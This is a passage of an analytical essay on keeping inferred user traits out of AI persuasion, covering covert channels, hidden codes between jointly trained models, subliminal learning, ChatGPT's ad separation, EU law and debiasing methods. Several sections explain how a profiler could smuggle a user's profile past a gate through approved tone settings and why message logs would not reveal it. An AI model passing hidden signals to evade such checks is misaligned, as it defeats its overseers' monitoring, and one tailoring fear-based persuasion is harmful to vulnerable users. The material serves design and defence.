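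### Forbidding the assistant to adapt

Louis Rosenberg, chief scientist of Unanimous AI, has proposed a restriction that would apply even if no profile existed. In *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), he compares a persuasive chatbot to a thermostat, which measures the temperature, compares it with a target and adjusts the heating. The chatbot tries an argument, senses the user's reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again. Its target is whatever the sponsor wants the user to do. Rosenberg asked regulators to consider, at a minimum, a ban on "closing the loop" around users for persuasive purposes, for example by barring platforms from tracking emotional reactions through voice and facial expression. In an article for the policy institute CEPA, he also proposed barring systems from using people's verbal reactions to target them.

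Rosenberg's latest version (2026) is stricter. He would forbid closed loops that aim to talk users into anything they did not explicitly ask for help with. Even when users did ask, he would allow such loops only for medical, health and educational purposes, and only if the user opts in for each case.

The proposal addresses a real gap in the two-component design. The writer can find and exploit a customer's weakness within a few turns, even if nothing crosses the gate. Suppose the writer receives no settings and the customer hesitates over the £40. The writer mentions lost luggage, and the customer shows no interest. It then mentions a hospital bill, and the customer asks how often that happens, so the writer keeps talking about hospital bills.

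Answering a follow-up question is also a way of adapting to a reaction. Rosenberg separates the two by their goal, but the data flows are the same, so an inspector would have to establish the assistant's goal. A rule that fixes the sales content would be easier to check. The assistant could show everyone the same description of the cover and answer questions about it, without offering new reasons to buy.

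The ban also covers only a feedback loop around one person. A company can run a slower loop around all its customers by recording which answers led to sales, retraining the model on them and deploying it again. The resulting model could open with the hospital bill whenever a question sounded anxious, without adjusting its tactics during any conversation.

### How much an approved message can carry

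Even when a gate works perfectly, the messages it approves can carry more information than their names suggest. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. He sorted the ways data could leak into three groups: storage that the program can write and others can read, legitimate channels, and "covert channels" not intended for communication, such as the program's effect on how fast the machine runs. The bill for the service is a legitimate channel because the owner has to see it, but the program can encode the customer's data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but can't eliminate it.

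The tone setting can leak information about the user, much as the bill can in Lampson's example. Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything the program sends through such channels. Here, the user would choose the tone with no input from the profiler. He also required a confined program to have no memory between calls. The writer needs the same restriction, or it could collect a little more of the profile each turn. Where complete blocking is impractical, he suggested limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

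A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes such a limit exact. Let *T* be the trait, *M* the message and *Y* the answer, and suppose for now that the trait can affect the answer only through the message. With *k* possible messages,

I(*T*; *Y*) ≤ I(*T*; *M*) ≤ log₂ *k*.

To see why, add up what *M* and *Y* together tell about *T* in two different orders:

I(*T*; *M*) + I(*T*; *Y* | *M*) = I(*T*; *Y*) + I(*T*; *M* | *Y*).

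Once *M* is known, the answer gives no further information about the trait, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(*T*; *Y*) cannot exceed I(*T*; *M*). The answer therefore contains no more information about the trait than the message does, however capable the writer is.

A real writer also reads the request *Q*, and the bound becomes

I(*T*; *Q*, *Y*) ≤ I(*T*; *Q*) + log₂ *k*.

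The gate therefore limits only what the settings add to whatever the request already gives away.

Suppose the profiler sorts each user into one of three levels on each of the five personality traits. There are 3⁵ = 243 possible profiles, so identifying one takes log₂ 243 ≈ 7.9 bits. A setting with 16 tones carries up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits a turn, so two turns allow 16 × 16 = 256 combinations, enough for every profile. If the profiles are numbered from 0 to 242 and the tones from 0 to 15, profile 157 is 9 × 16 + 13, and sending tone 9 and then tone 13 identifies it exactly. The gate receives only two approved tones.

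| What the profiler controls | Bits per turn, at most | Turns needed for any of 243 profiles |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no setting | 1 | 8 |
| Three reading levels | 1.58 | 5 |
| 16 tones | 4 | 2 |
| One yes/no setting that the gate flips at random a quarter of the time | 0.19 | At least 42 |

Adding noise, as in the last row, slows the leak without ending it. Lampson noted that a suitable code gets information through a noisy channel however faint the signal. Noise also harms the people the setting should help. If the setting calls for simple wording, a quarter of those who need it would not get it. Fixing the tone once for each user would be a better limit, because the total would then remain at 4 bits however long the user stayed.

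The 7.9 bits are also a worst case, in which all profiles are equally common. A seller may need only the one bit that separates anxious customers from calm ones, and a limit low enough to protect that bit would stop the profiler from sending even a yes/no setting. Capacity limits therefore protect the whole profile better than they protect any single trait in it.

FIDES ranks types of output by how much information they can carry, from yes/no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. A policy may then accept a yes/no answer drawn from data that it would otherwise block. This is sensible for FIDES's purpose, because one bit leaves an attacker little room to smuggle in instructions, but it would be risky for a firewall around traits.

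### How training creates a code

Capacity is only an upper limit on what the profiler can send, but training can produce a code that uses it even if no engineer at the insurer designs one. When a developer trains the profiler and the writer together on sales, the training procedure estimates how a small change to each of the profiler's weights would affect the final score, after the writer has acted on the message. These estimates, called gradients, pass back through the interface from the writer to the profiler. (Fixed options such as 16 tones need an approximation or reinforcement learning, but training still favors messages that increase sales.) If sending tone 9 for anxious customers happens to help the writer sell, training makes the profiler more likely to send it and strengthens the writer's response to it. The gate's list may describe tone 9 as "warm and informal", but the description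 doesn't affect the score.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a hidden code between two image networks. One network turned aerial photographs into maps, and the other turned the maps back into photographs. Training on about 1,000 images of each kind rewarded realistic maps and faithful reconstructions. A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, yet the reconstructions recovered details such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof, where the map showed plain grey. The first network had hidden these details in the map as variations too faint to see.

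The second network also adapted during training, so smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to control the photograph it produced. Chu and colleagues warn that when two networks are trained jointly, one may exploit the other's sensitivity to tiny changes.

The code was fragile. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstructions almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as an ordinary JPEG file destroyed them. This gives some support to coarse interfaces, because a list of 16 tones has no room for faint variations. But the researchers compressed the maps only after training. If they had compressed them during training, it would probably have produced a code that survived compression. Limiting the interface to 16 options restricts how much information a code can carry, but training can still determine what each option means.

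Inspecting the messages may not reveal a code either. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes and investigates it. A "teacher" model, instructed to love owls, continues sequences of numbers, and a filter discards any output that contains anything else. A "student" that starts from the same base model and trains on those numbers often acquires the preference for owls.

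*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, an efficient training method that restricts how a model's weights can change. Feng and colleagues dispute this. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student trained with the tightest LoRA restriction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained without restriction. Unrestricted training could also pass on the preference, but it needed far more data. Restricting how much the model could change made the hidden transfer stronger, even though such a restriction sounds like a precaution.

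The transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, training on the teacher's output shifts the student in the same direction, and part of that direction is specific to the model. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

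These experiments are only an analogy for a firewall, because in them a model's own preference passes through training data, whereas a firewall has to stop a user's trait from passing through messages during use. They do not show that a profiler and a writer would develop a hidden code, but they do suggest that a log of innocent-looking messages is poor evidence that an interface isn't leaking traits. They also give a reason to avoid training the writer on the profiler's text, and to avoid the cheapest design, which builds both components from the same base model.

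### The route back through the user

The bound on the gate counts the request separately, but in a long conversation the assistant's own answers affect what the user says next. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, measured this effect in assistants with memory. A language model played 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from a real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. Each simulated user had 80 sessions with a support assistant, which added a summary of every session to a record. The assistant could consult the record in only one of the experiment's two versions. In both, the researchers then tested how many attributes a model could infer from the whole record.

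All four models tested gave better answers when they consulted the record. Consulting it also made the record more revealing by the later sessions, although it sometimes made it less revealing early on. More than a third of the answers brought up something from an earlier session, often by treating it as known. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, the assistant assumes shift work in a later session, and the user confirms it and adds a new detail, which goes into the next summary. After the opening message of a session, users revealed the exact value of an attribute in 18.5% of their messages when the assistant had memory and 12.1% when it did not.

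The process reinforces itself. When the researchers removed the assistant's mentions of an attribute for ten sessions, later disclosures fell by about twice as much as the loss of users' immediate replies would explain. Refusing to answer did not protect users. After users declined to discuss health insurance, the model's next guess shifted towards "not covered", which made it more accurate for uninsured users and less accurate for insured ones.

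In the two-component design, the gate limits what the profiler sends to the writer but not what the customer says in reply, so one approved message can lead the customer to reveal far more than the message contained. Suppose the profiler uses a one-bit setting to make the writer mention medical treatment, and the customer replies that hospitals have terrified them since their father died in one. The request to the writer now contains the information the gate was meant to withhold, and the profiler adds it to the record.

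That goes beyond the study's evidence, since its attributes were demographic and most of its users were simulated. In a pilot with eight people, every participant had more attributes that first became inferable with memory on than with memory off. Results may differ for psychological traits, because people usually confirm their anxiety less readily than their shift pattern.

The most effective remedy was an instruction to the assistant not to state, assume or ask about a user's attributes unless the user raised them. In the two models where Kaneko and colleagues tested it, the instruction reduced exposure in the record to about the no-memory level, left helpfulness unchanged and kept most of the gain in continuity between sessions. Anonymizing the users' messages also reduced exposure but lost nearly all of that gain. The instruction would do less against covert persuasion, because it rules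 out content that suits only people with a certain attribute, and a story about a hospital bill could suit anybody.

### Fixed vocabularies, separate training and blocked gradients

The closest experimental evidence on repairing a leaky interface comes from image recognition. A concept bottleneck model has one component that looks at, say, a photograph of a bird and reports on a list of concepts such as wing colour. Another component names the species from those reports alone. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal test for whether a report carries more than its name implies. If *C* is the true concept, *Ĉ* the component's report of it and *S* the species, the report leaks when

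I(*Ĉ*; *S*) > I(*C*; *S*).

Joint training encourages leaks of this kind because, according to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), it pushes the reports to encode everything that helps with the final task. The same paper shows that training the reporting component first, before it has any contact with the task, is not enough to prevent leaks. In its experiment, the reporting component learned to recognize particular handwritten digits and reported probabilities, which another component used to judge whether a digit was odd or even. The reports for "4" preserved the main way in which all the images differed from one another. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes high accuracy in such a test even with concepts that should have been uninformative. A report that an image is "31% likely to be a 4" is in effect a measurement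 of its shape, and a profiler that reported "31% reassuring" would be measuring the user in the same way.

Passing only definite values from a fixed list removes that fine detail. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested for leaks by retraining a model with its concept labels shuffled among the images, so that the labels carried no information about the pictures. With ten image classes, a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then be right 10% of the time, and higher accuracy reveals a leak. The paper's own model, in which the final classifier receives definite concept values, showed no sign of a leak.

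Developers can also block the gradients, so that training on the final score never changes the component that sends the messages. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. In sequential training, developers train the sender first, then freeze it and train the receiver on the sender's messages. In independent training, they train the receiver on true concept labels, and it gets the sender's messages only in use. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worse, because the messages contain errors that were absent from the receiver's training data.

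Blocking gradients need not reduce accuracy much. On a standard set of bird photographs, *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 69.9% accuracy for an ordinary sequential model and 70.4% for an independent one. Its own sequential model reached 72.1% with 16 concepts and 73.8% with 112. The paper calls this approach a "zero-leakage protocol", but the digit experiment shows that blocking gradients alone does not eliminate leakage.

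These remedies would stop the insurance assistant's profiler from inventing a code, but the writer could still learn what honest messages imply about customers. Suppose the profiler, trained separately, sends "reassuring" for 80% of anxious customers and 20% of calm ones, because those are the customers the tone suits. A writer trained on sales can learn to use the alarming opening whenever it receives "reassuring", while keeping its tone soothing. With the invented sales figures used earlier, 27% of anxious customers and 14% of calm ones would then buy, an average of 20.5%. Using the alarming opening for everyone would average 20%, so tailoring still sells more, even though both components follow the rules and the setting accurately describes the tone.

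A developer could counter this by assigning the settings at random while the writer trains. The "reassuring" setting would then be unrelated to the reader, so the writer could learn from it only how to carry out the instruction. This method is extrapolated from the shuffling test on images. The writer could still infer the reader's anxiety from the wording of the question, and the method would not remove the incentive to alarm everyone.

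## Advertising rules and the separation of ads from answers in ChatGPT

OpenAI already separates ads from answers in ChatGPT at a very large scale. It began showing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, and in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) it promised "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence the answers. Under this policy, an insurer can pay to appear below an answer about travel cover but not to have the answer mention a hospital bill. By 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), tens of thousands of advertisers were using the platform and revenue was running at $1 billion a year.

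ChatGPT shows ads to adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on these two plans.

Answer independence keeps advertisers from influencing the answer. The user's traits can still affect persuasion, because an ad is persuasive output too, and a system can use those traits to choose which ad to show.

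### What OpenAI keeps apart

OpenAI describes several barriers in its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its responses. By default, the chat model can't see the ads. Viewing, hiding or clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory, so a click on an insurance ad is not saved there as an interest in insurance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) adds that the advertising services, models and code are separate from those that write the answers, and that answers still arrive on time if the ad system is slow or fails.

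If the systems work as OpenAI describes, they satisfy noninterference from ads to answers. With the same user, history and question, the distribution of answers would stay the same even if an insurer doubled its bid or withdrew its ad. As with the profiler and the writer, the guarantee comes from how the systems are connected.

The user can make a fairly narrow exception to this separation, a form of declassification, by choosing "Ask ChatGPT" in an ad's menu. This passes the ad to the chat model so that it can answer questions about the ad. OpenAI says advertisers do not influence these responses either, but the model's input now includes the advertiser's text, and the model can't discuss the ad without depending on that text. Later chats can also refer to the conversation if the user lets ChatGPT use their chat history.

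OpenAI also makes promises that separating the ad system from the chat model can't enforce. It says that it optimizes answers for helpfulness, not for time spent in ChatGPT. A company could keep every ad out of the chat model's input and still train the model to keep people talking, which would give the company more places to show ads. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it does this, but inspecting the connections between the two systems would not verify the promise, because it is about how OpenAI trains the model.

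### How the ad system reads the conversation

The ad system needs to know what the user is talking about, and it uses a language model of its own to find out. EconoTimes describes roughly this sequence:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. It uses these to search for ads that might fit.
2. A language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
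3. Separate checks assess each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, and filters apply the advertisers' targeting choices and OpenAI's policies.
4. An auction, not the language model, settles the placement and the price.
5. A last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.
6. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) likewise describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns. This model has no connection to the one that writes the answers, but it reads the same conversation. It may therefore be able to infer as much from an anxious person's phrasing as any other language model can. The separate code keeps advertisers' money from influencing the answers, but the ads can still depend on the user's traits.

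OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: the basics*, a page for advertisers, describes the auction as relevance-weighted and second-price. OpenAI doesn't give the formula, but such auctions usually score each ad by multiplying its bid by its estimated relevance. The ad with the highest score wins, and its advertiser pays just enough to have beaten the runner-up.

In a hypothetical example, two people ask what to pack for a trip. A luggage brand bids $5 a click and a travel insurer bids $4. The system has stored that one of them worries about falling ill and rates the insurer's ad as more relevant to that person.

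| User | Luggage brand's score | Insurer's score | Ad shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | Luggage |
| Anxious | 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | Insurance |

If the anxious user clicks, the insurer pays 3.0 ÷ 0.8 = $3.75. The insurer didn't ask for anxious customers and never learned what the system remembered. Both users got the same packing list, so answer independence held, but the system's note about the anxious user determined which ad that user saw.

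OpenAI says its ad system selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes". OpenAI also sells campaigns optimized for conversions, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wants. A system that predicts those outcomes from past results could learn to show anxious people insurance ads without anyone writing that rule. The publicly described signals do not include personality or mood as such, but past chats can contain plenty of evidence of both.

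### Sensitive topics and age

OpenAI doesn't allow ads to appear near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. Some health and financial companies may advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that the rules for these companies had changed four times between March and August.

For the insurance customer, this should keep ads away from the month of questions about palpitations and headaches. But the rule only restricts where ads appear, so one could still appear beside a question about packing. OpenAI doesn't specify in its public description whether the "select signals" it may take from a user's wider history exclude past health questions. An engineer could also exclude those memories from ad selection. Otherwise, a health worry from June could affect an ad shown beside the packing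 question in July.

The ad restrictions depend on inference because OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it predicts belong to people under 18. It bases this prediction on signals such as stated age, usual times of use and the general topics discussed. A strict ban on inferred traits in the ad system would remove this protection. As with the gambler who should not see betting offers, a better rule would let the system use the estimate to withhold ads but not to choose them.

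### From memory to the ad by way of the answer

When ad personalization is on in OpenAI's settings, the user model can influence ads directly, because ad selection can draw on past chats, memory and the ads a user has hidden or engaged with. It can also influence ads indirectly through ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI's list of signals for personalized ads includes the current chat thread, "including personalized model responses".

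ChatGPT's memory holds the note "worries about health". When the customer asks for help planning a week in Japan, the chat model uses this note to make its answer more useful, adding a paragraph on English-speaking clinics. The ad system then scans the thread, detects the topic of medical care and selects the insurer. The customer never mentioned illness in this conversation, and the ad system got the topic from the answer without accessing the memory.

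Information in memory can influence an ad directly, or indirectly by shaping the answer that is then used to choose the ad. Blocking the direct route leaves the indirect one open, and a personalized answer, which may run to several hundred words, can carry a good deal of that information. Answer independence permits both routes because it only forbids ads from influencing answers.

Users have several settings that affect these routes:

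| Setting | Memory selects the ad directly | Memory affects the ad through the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ad personalization on, past chats and memory allowed | Yes | Yes |
| Ad personalization on, past chats and memory switched off for ads | No | Probably |
| Ad personalization off | No | Unclear |
| Temporary Chat | No ads | No ads |
| Ad-free plan or option | No ads | No ads |

The second row is marked "probably" because OpenAI's promises support different answers. OpenAI says that with this switch off, past chats and memory "won't be used to inform the ads you see". Read broadly, that would rule out using the paragraph on clinics as a signal. But turning the switch off also makes ads rely more on the current thread, which for personalized ads includes personalized answers.

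When personalization is completely off, ads are still based on the current thread, but not on other threads or the user's ad history. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) quotes the wording of the setting: "Ads may still be based on your current chat." OpenAI mentions personalized responses only in its list for users with personalization on, which may mean that the ad system does not use them when personalization is off, though OpenAI does not say so outright.

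A user who wants to be certain can use Temporary Chat, which neither uses nor updates memory and shows no ads. Plus and Pro subscriptions also remove ads, as does a Free plan option with lower message limits and fewer tools. Turning off memory would close the indirect route, because answers could no longer reflect stored notes. Each of these options requires the user to pay or give up features. ChatGPT has no setting that lets the assistant use memory in its answers while the ad system receives only the user's own words. An engineer could build one by giving the ad system the user's messages without the replies, but a follow-up such as "how much do those clinics charge?" would still reveal the topic of the reply.

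### Whether past chats count

Press reports from August 2026 appear to contradict each other on whether ChatGPT uses people's history to personalize ads. Teixeira (2026), in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*, reported from Brazil that it does. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote that ChatGPT doesn't use memories of earlier chats to select ads, "at least not yet", and that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before personalizing their ads. Until then, OpenAI would select ads using the current topic and limited context such as general location and device type.

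Both are probably right, but about different places. OpenAI's February announcement listed past chats among the information used to match ads. According to its help page, personalized ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Pogorelec doesn't name a region, but the article appeared on 31 August, the day OpenAI opened ad sales across Europe and several other regions. The article's account fits the European launch but not the American or Brazilian ones. Therefore, if customers in Munich and Chicago had identical memories and asked identical questions, those memories would affect only the Chicago customer's ad.

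### What advertisers can bring with them

The trait can come from the conversation, from ChatGPT's memory or from an advertiser. For *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026), the news site 404 Media tested the system by buying two ads warning that ChatGPT isn't private. OpenAI let the site attach "context hints", which describe the conversations in which an ad may be relevant. The site asked for people discussing privacy, the privacy of ChatGPT chats or current technology. OpenAI tells advertisers that hints guide the matching but are not exact rules.

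Cox also found that an advertiser can build an "audience" by uploading email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. To target a list, the advertiser needs more than 25,000 entries according to Cox, or at least 25,000 matched users according to OpenAI's spokesperson. Advertisers can use smaller lists only to exclude people.

The minimum makes it hard to aim an ad at one person, but it does little to stop targeting by trait. An insurer could select 25,000 past customers who bought extra cover after an alarming email and upload their addresses. The ad would then go to people chosen because fear works on them, even though OpenAI had inferred nothing about their anxiety and the insurer had seen no chats. Exclusion lists might also weaken the minimum if an advertiser could target a large list and exclude nearly everyone on it. OpenAI's spokesperson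 said advertisers cannot see who matched or select specific people within an audience, which suggests some guard against this.

OpenAI also receives information from other websites. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, traced a cookie that ChatGPT ties to a user's account. Advertisers install OpenAI code on their own sites, and when a user visits, the code sends OpenAI the cookie and data about the page. Buchodi reproduced the mechanism on a phone and checked it against traffic from 936 advertisers' trackers on 1,029 hostnames. The test shows that OpenAI can connect browsing on those sites to a ChatGPT account, but not that it uses the browsing to choose that person's ads. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI uses such tools to measure and optimize campaigns.

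OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks, and no access to chats or memories. But a click can still reveal something about a user, because it takes them to the advertiser's site. If the insurer ran that ad only with the hint "people worried about falling ill abroad", it can guess that anyone who arrives from the ad has that worry. The guess will often be wrong because hints are imprecise, but the insurer still knows more than it did before.

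In September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. After clicking an ad, a user can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. OpenAI's help page says that an advertiser whom a user messages through an ad sees only those messages, not the rest of the user's history. But answer independence concerns ChatGPT's own answers, not those of a sponsor's agent. The agent could run the feedback loop that Rosenberg wants to ban.

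### Anthropic's and Meta's policies

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its assistant Claude would have no ads. Claude would show no sponsored links beside conversations, and advertisers would not influence its responses or place products in them. Anthropic's argument against designs like OpenAI's was that even ads that appear separately and don't affect the answers give a company a reason to increase the time people spend with the assistant, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. The policy also suits Anthropic's business, since it sells subscriptions and business services, and the company left open the possibility of revisiting the decision. The policy prevents a user's inferred traits from being used to choose ads in Claude, but it does not stop Claude from adapting its own advice to those traits.

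Meta, by contrast, announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalize the content and ads they see on its other services. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. Meta excluded several subjects, including health, religion, sexual orientation and political views, and did not launch the change in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Because these exclusions filter by topic, they would cover the questions about palpitations but could miss a tendency to worry, which can show in how someone writes about hiking.

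### What European Union law requires

Several EU laws each forbid some uses of inferred traits in persuasion, but EU law has no general rule requiring an assistant to keep the two separate.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a firewall between uses. Under its purpose limitation principle (Article 5(1)(b)), a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not process it further in ways incompatible with them. If ChatGPT stores "worries about health" to give better answers, using that information to select ads is a separate purpose. OpenAI would have to show that the two purposes are compatible, given factors such as the link between them and the sensitivity of the data, or obtain consent. An opt-in of the kind Pogorelec describes fits that requirement. People can also object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including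 related profiling, and the company must then stop. In a 2024 case between Max Schrems and Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a platform may not use all the personal data it holds to target ads without limits on time or type of data.

Under the GDPR, consent can therefore allow inferred traits to be used for ads. But even with consent, Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show ads based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data, such as health, religion or political opinions. The Act has applied in full since February 2024. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data revealing such facts only indirectly can fall into these categories, so an inferred illness may be covered even if the user never mentioned it. A diagnosis of an anxiety disorder is health data. It is less clear whether a note that someone tends to worry also counts, and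 scores for extraversion or openness normally fall outside the special categories.

It is also uncertain how far Article 26 applies to chatbots. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, but most chats are private. The act treats search engines as a separate category, and Article 26 covers only platforms. If regulators treated a chatbot as a search engine, it could face the act's other duties but not those in Article 26.

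The AI Act regulates the persuasion itself. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Frightening a customer into spending £40 on unnecessary insurance would probably not qualify, but pushing a person in debt towards ruinous loans might. Ordinary anxiety is not among the vulnerabilities in (b), though a serious disorder could count as a disability. According to the act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices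 that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which may address the insurance example more directly. The act would cover manipulative design and unfair personalization, among other things. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year, and it would become law only if the European Parliament and the member states adopted it.

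None of these laws requires ChatGPT's answers to be independent of advertising. EU consumer law requires companies to disclose paid placement in search results and paid promotion in editorial content. A sponsor that secretly bought a place in an answer would therefore break the law, but a company that openly let sponsors influence its recommendations would not necessarily do so. OpenAI's promise to users that ads will not influence answers goes beyond what the law requires.

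## Making a model answer different users alike

OpenAI's barriers keep advertisers from influencing ChatGPT's answers, but they don't stop the chat model from answering an anxious user and a calm one differently. A single model has no connection for an engineer to cut, so two approaches instead aim for counterfactual invariance, which means the substance of an answer stays the same when only an irrelevant attribute of the user changes. One approach filters the request before the model reads it, and the other trains the model to respond alike to versions of a request that differ only in that attribute.

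### Filtering the request

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, built a filter for input from users who state their identity. They first asked Llama-3.3-70B the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as 18 kinds of user, such as a teenager, a Hindu or someone with a PhD. Accuracy differed by up to 3.8 percentage points across these identities. They also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activations, to tell true answers from false ones. The probe was right 86–87% of the time for every identity. They conclude that a stated identity affects the model's answers without changing its internal representation of what is true, so they filter the model's input instead of changing its weights.

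Their method, Identity-Robust Generation, has three stages:

1. A text-tagging tool marks any phrase that states the user's age, race, education or similar. For each phrase, a language model judges whether removing it would change the information the answer needs.
2. A language model rewrites the request without the irrelevant phrases, and the main model answers the rewritten version.
3. Optionally, the model adapts the style of this neutral answer to the stated identity. A check compares the two versions, and if the meaning has changed, the user gets the neutral one.

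Suppose a customer writes, "I'm a nervous traveller with a heart condition. Is the extra medical cover worth £40?" Zhang and colleagues did not include personality or health in their categories, but if an engineer added them, the filter should remove "nervous" and keep the heart condition, because only the heart condition affects what the policy pays for.

Without the third stage, the method's guarantee doesn't depend on the answering model's training. If two requests are identical after rewriting, their answers have the same distribution, provided the model receives nothing else about the user. A memory summary such as "worries about health" would break that condition, so the filter would have to cover memory too.

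Zhang and colleagues tested the first two stages with three models and four benchmarks. TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro measure factual accuracy and general knowledge, AmbigQA measures how completely a model handles ambiguous questions, and StrongReject measures how reliably it refuses harmful requests. If *s*ᵢ is a model's score for identity *i* and *s̄* is its average over all *n* identities, its bias is

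PB = (1/*n*) Σ |*s*ᵢ − *s̄*|.

The filter reduced this bias by 77% on TruthfulQA, 89% on MMLU-Pro, 73% on AmbigQA and 57% on StrongReject. Llama's scores stayed within 0.3 percentage points of its scores on requests that mentioned no identity, so the rewriting did not make the answers worse.

These percentage reductions are large, but the bias before filtering was already below one percentage point in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The 89% figure also depends heavily on one model, gpt-oss-20B, whose bias on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.48 points to 0.25. For the other two models, the reductions on that benchmark were 53% and 63%.

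A simpler remedy is to instruct the model not to assume or use the user's identity. This reduced bias by 11% on TruthfulQA, 73% on MMLU-Pro and 10% on AmbigQA, but increased it by 32% on StrongReject. The 73% reduction came almost entirely from gpt-oss-20B, and Llama's bias on the same benchmark rose slightly. Kaneko and colleagues had good results with an instruction not to state or ask about attributes. A model can probably follow a rule about what to say more easily than a rule about what may influence it.

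### What the filter leaves in

Zhang and colleagues inspected 500 of the rewritten requests and agreed with 98.8% of them. One error was removing "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. Another was keeping "I am a full-time worker" in front of a question about whether Americans work longer hours than they used to, presumably because the phrase was on the same topic. For the insurance assistant, removing too much could be the more serious mistake, because if a filter dropped "I'm 71" as irrelevant, the user might not learn of an age limit in the policy.

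More seriously, the filter removes only what users state outright. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that writing style, earlier context and expressed preferences can also lead a model to make assumptions about the user, and leave that problem to future work. The anonymizer that Staab and colleagues tested had the same weakness. If the insurance customer writes, "What if I collapse over there and nobody can reach my family??", the filter finds no identity to remove, and the model can still infer that the customer is worried.

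An engineer could have a language model paraphrase every request into neutral prose. That would hide the double question marks, but someone would have to decide how to handle the remark about family. It might be only a sign of worry, or a question about whether the policy includes an emergency contact service.

The optional third stage is risky for a different reason. It brings the identity back after the filter has removed it, and its check compares meaning, so an answer could pass whether it sounds urgent or soothing. Zhang and colleagues tested this stage only on reading level, adapting answers for high-school students and people with PhDs. It changed the reading level substantially while keeping bias low. A firewall could allow that adjustment and no others.

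### Training on pairs of prompts

Training might reach cues that a filter misses, because the developer changes how the model responds to a cue without having to delete it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied two cases in which irrelevant text changes a model's answer. In sycophancy, the user states an opinion and the model agrees with it. In a jailbreak, the user wraps a forbidden request in text that gets the model to comply. Each training example pairs a clean prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", with a wrapped one that puts "I like answer A" before the same question.

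The output-level version, Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The original model answers the clean prompt, and training then makes that answer *y* more likely after the wrapped prompt by minimizing

−log π(*y* | wrapped prompt),

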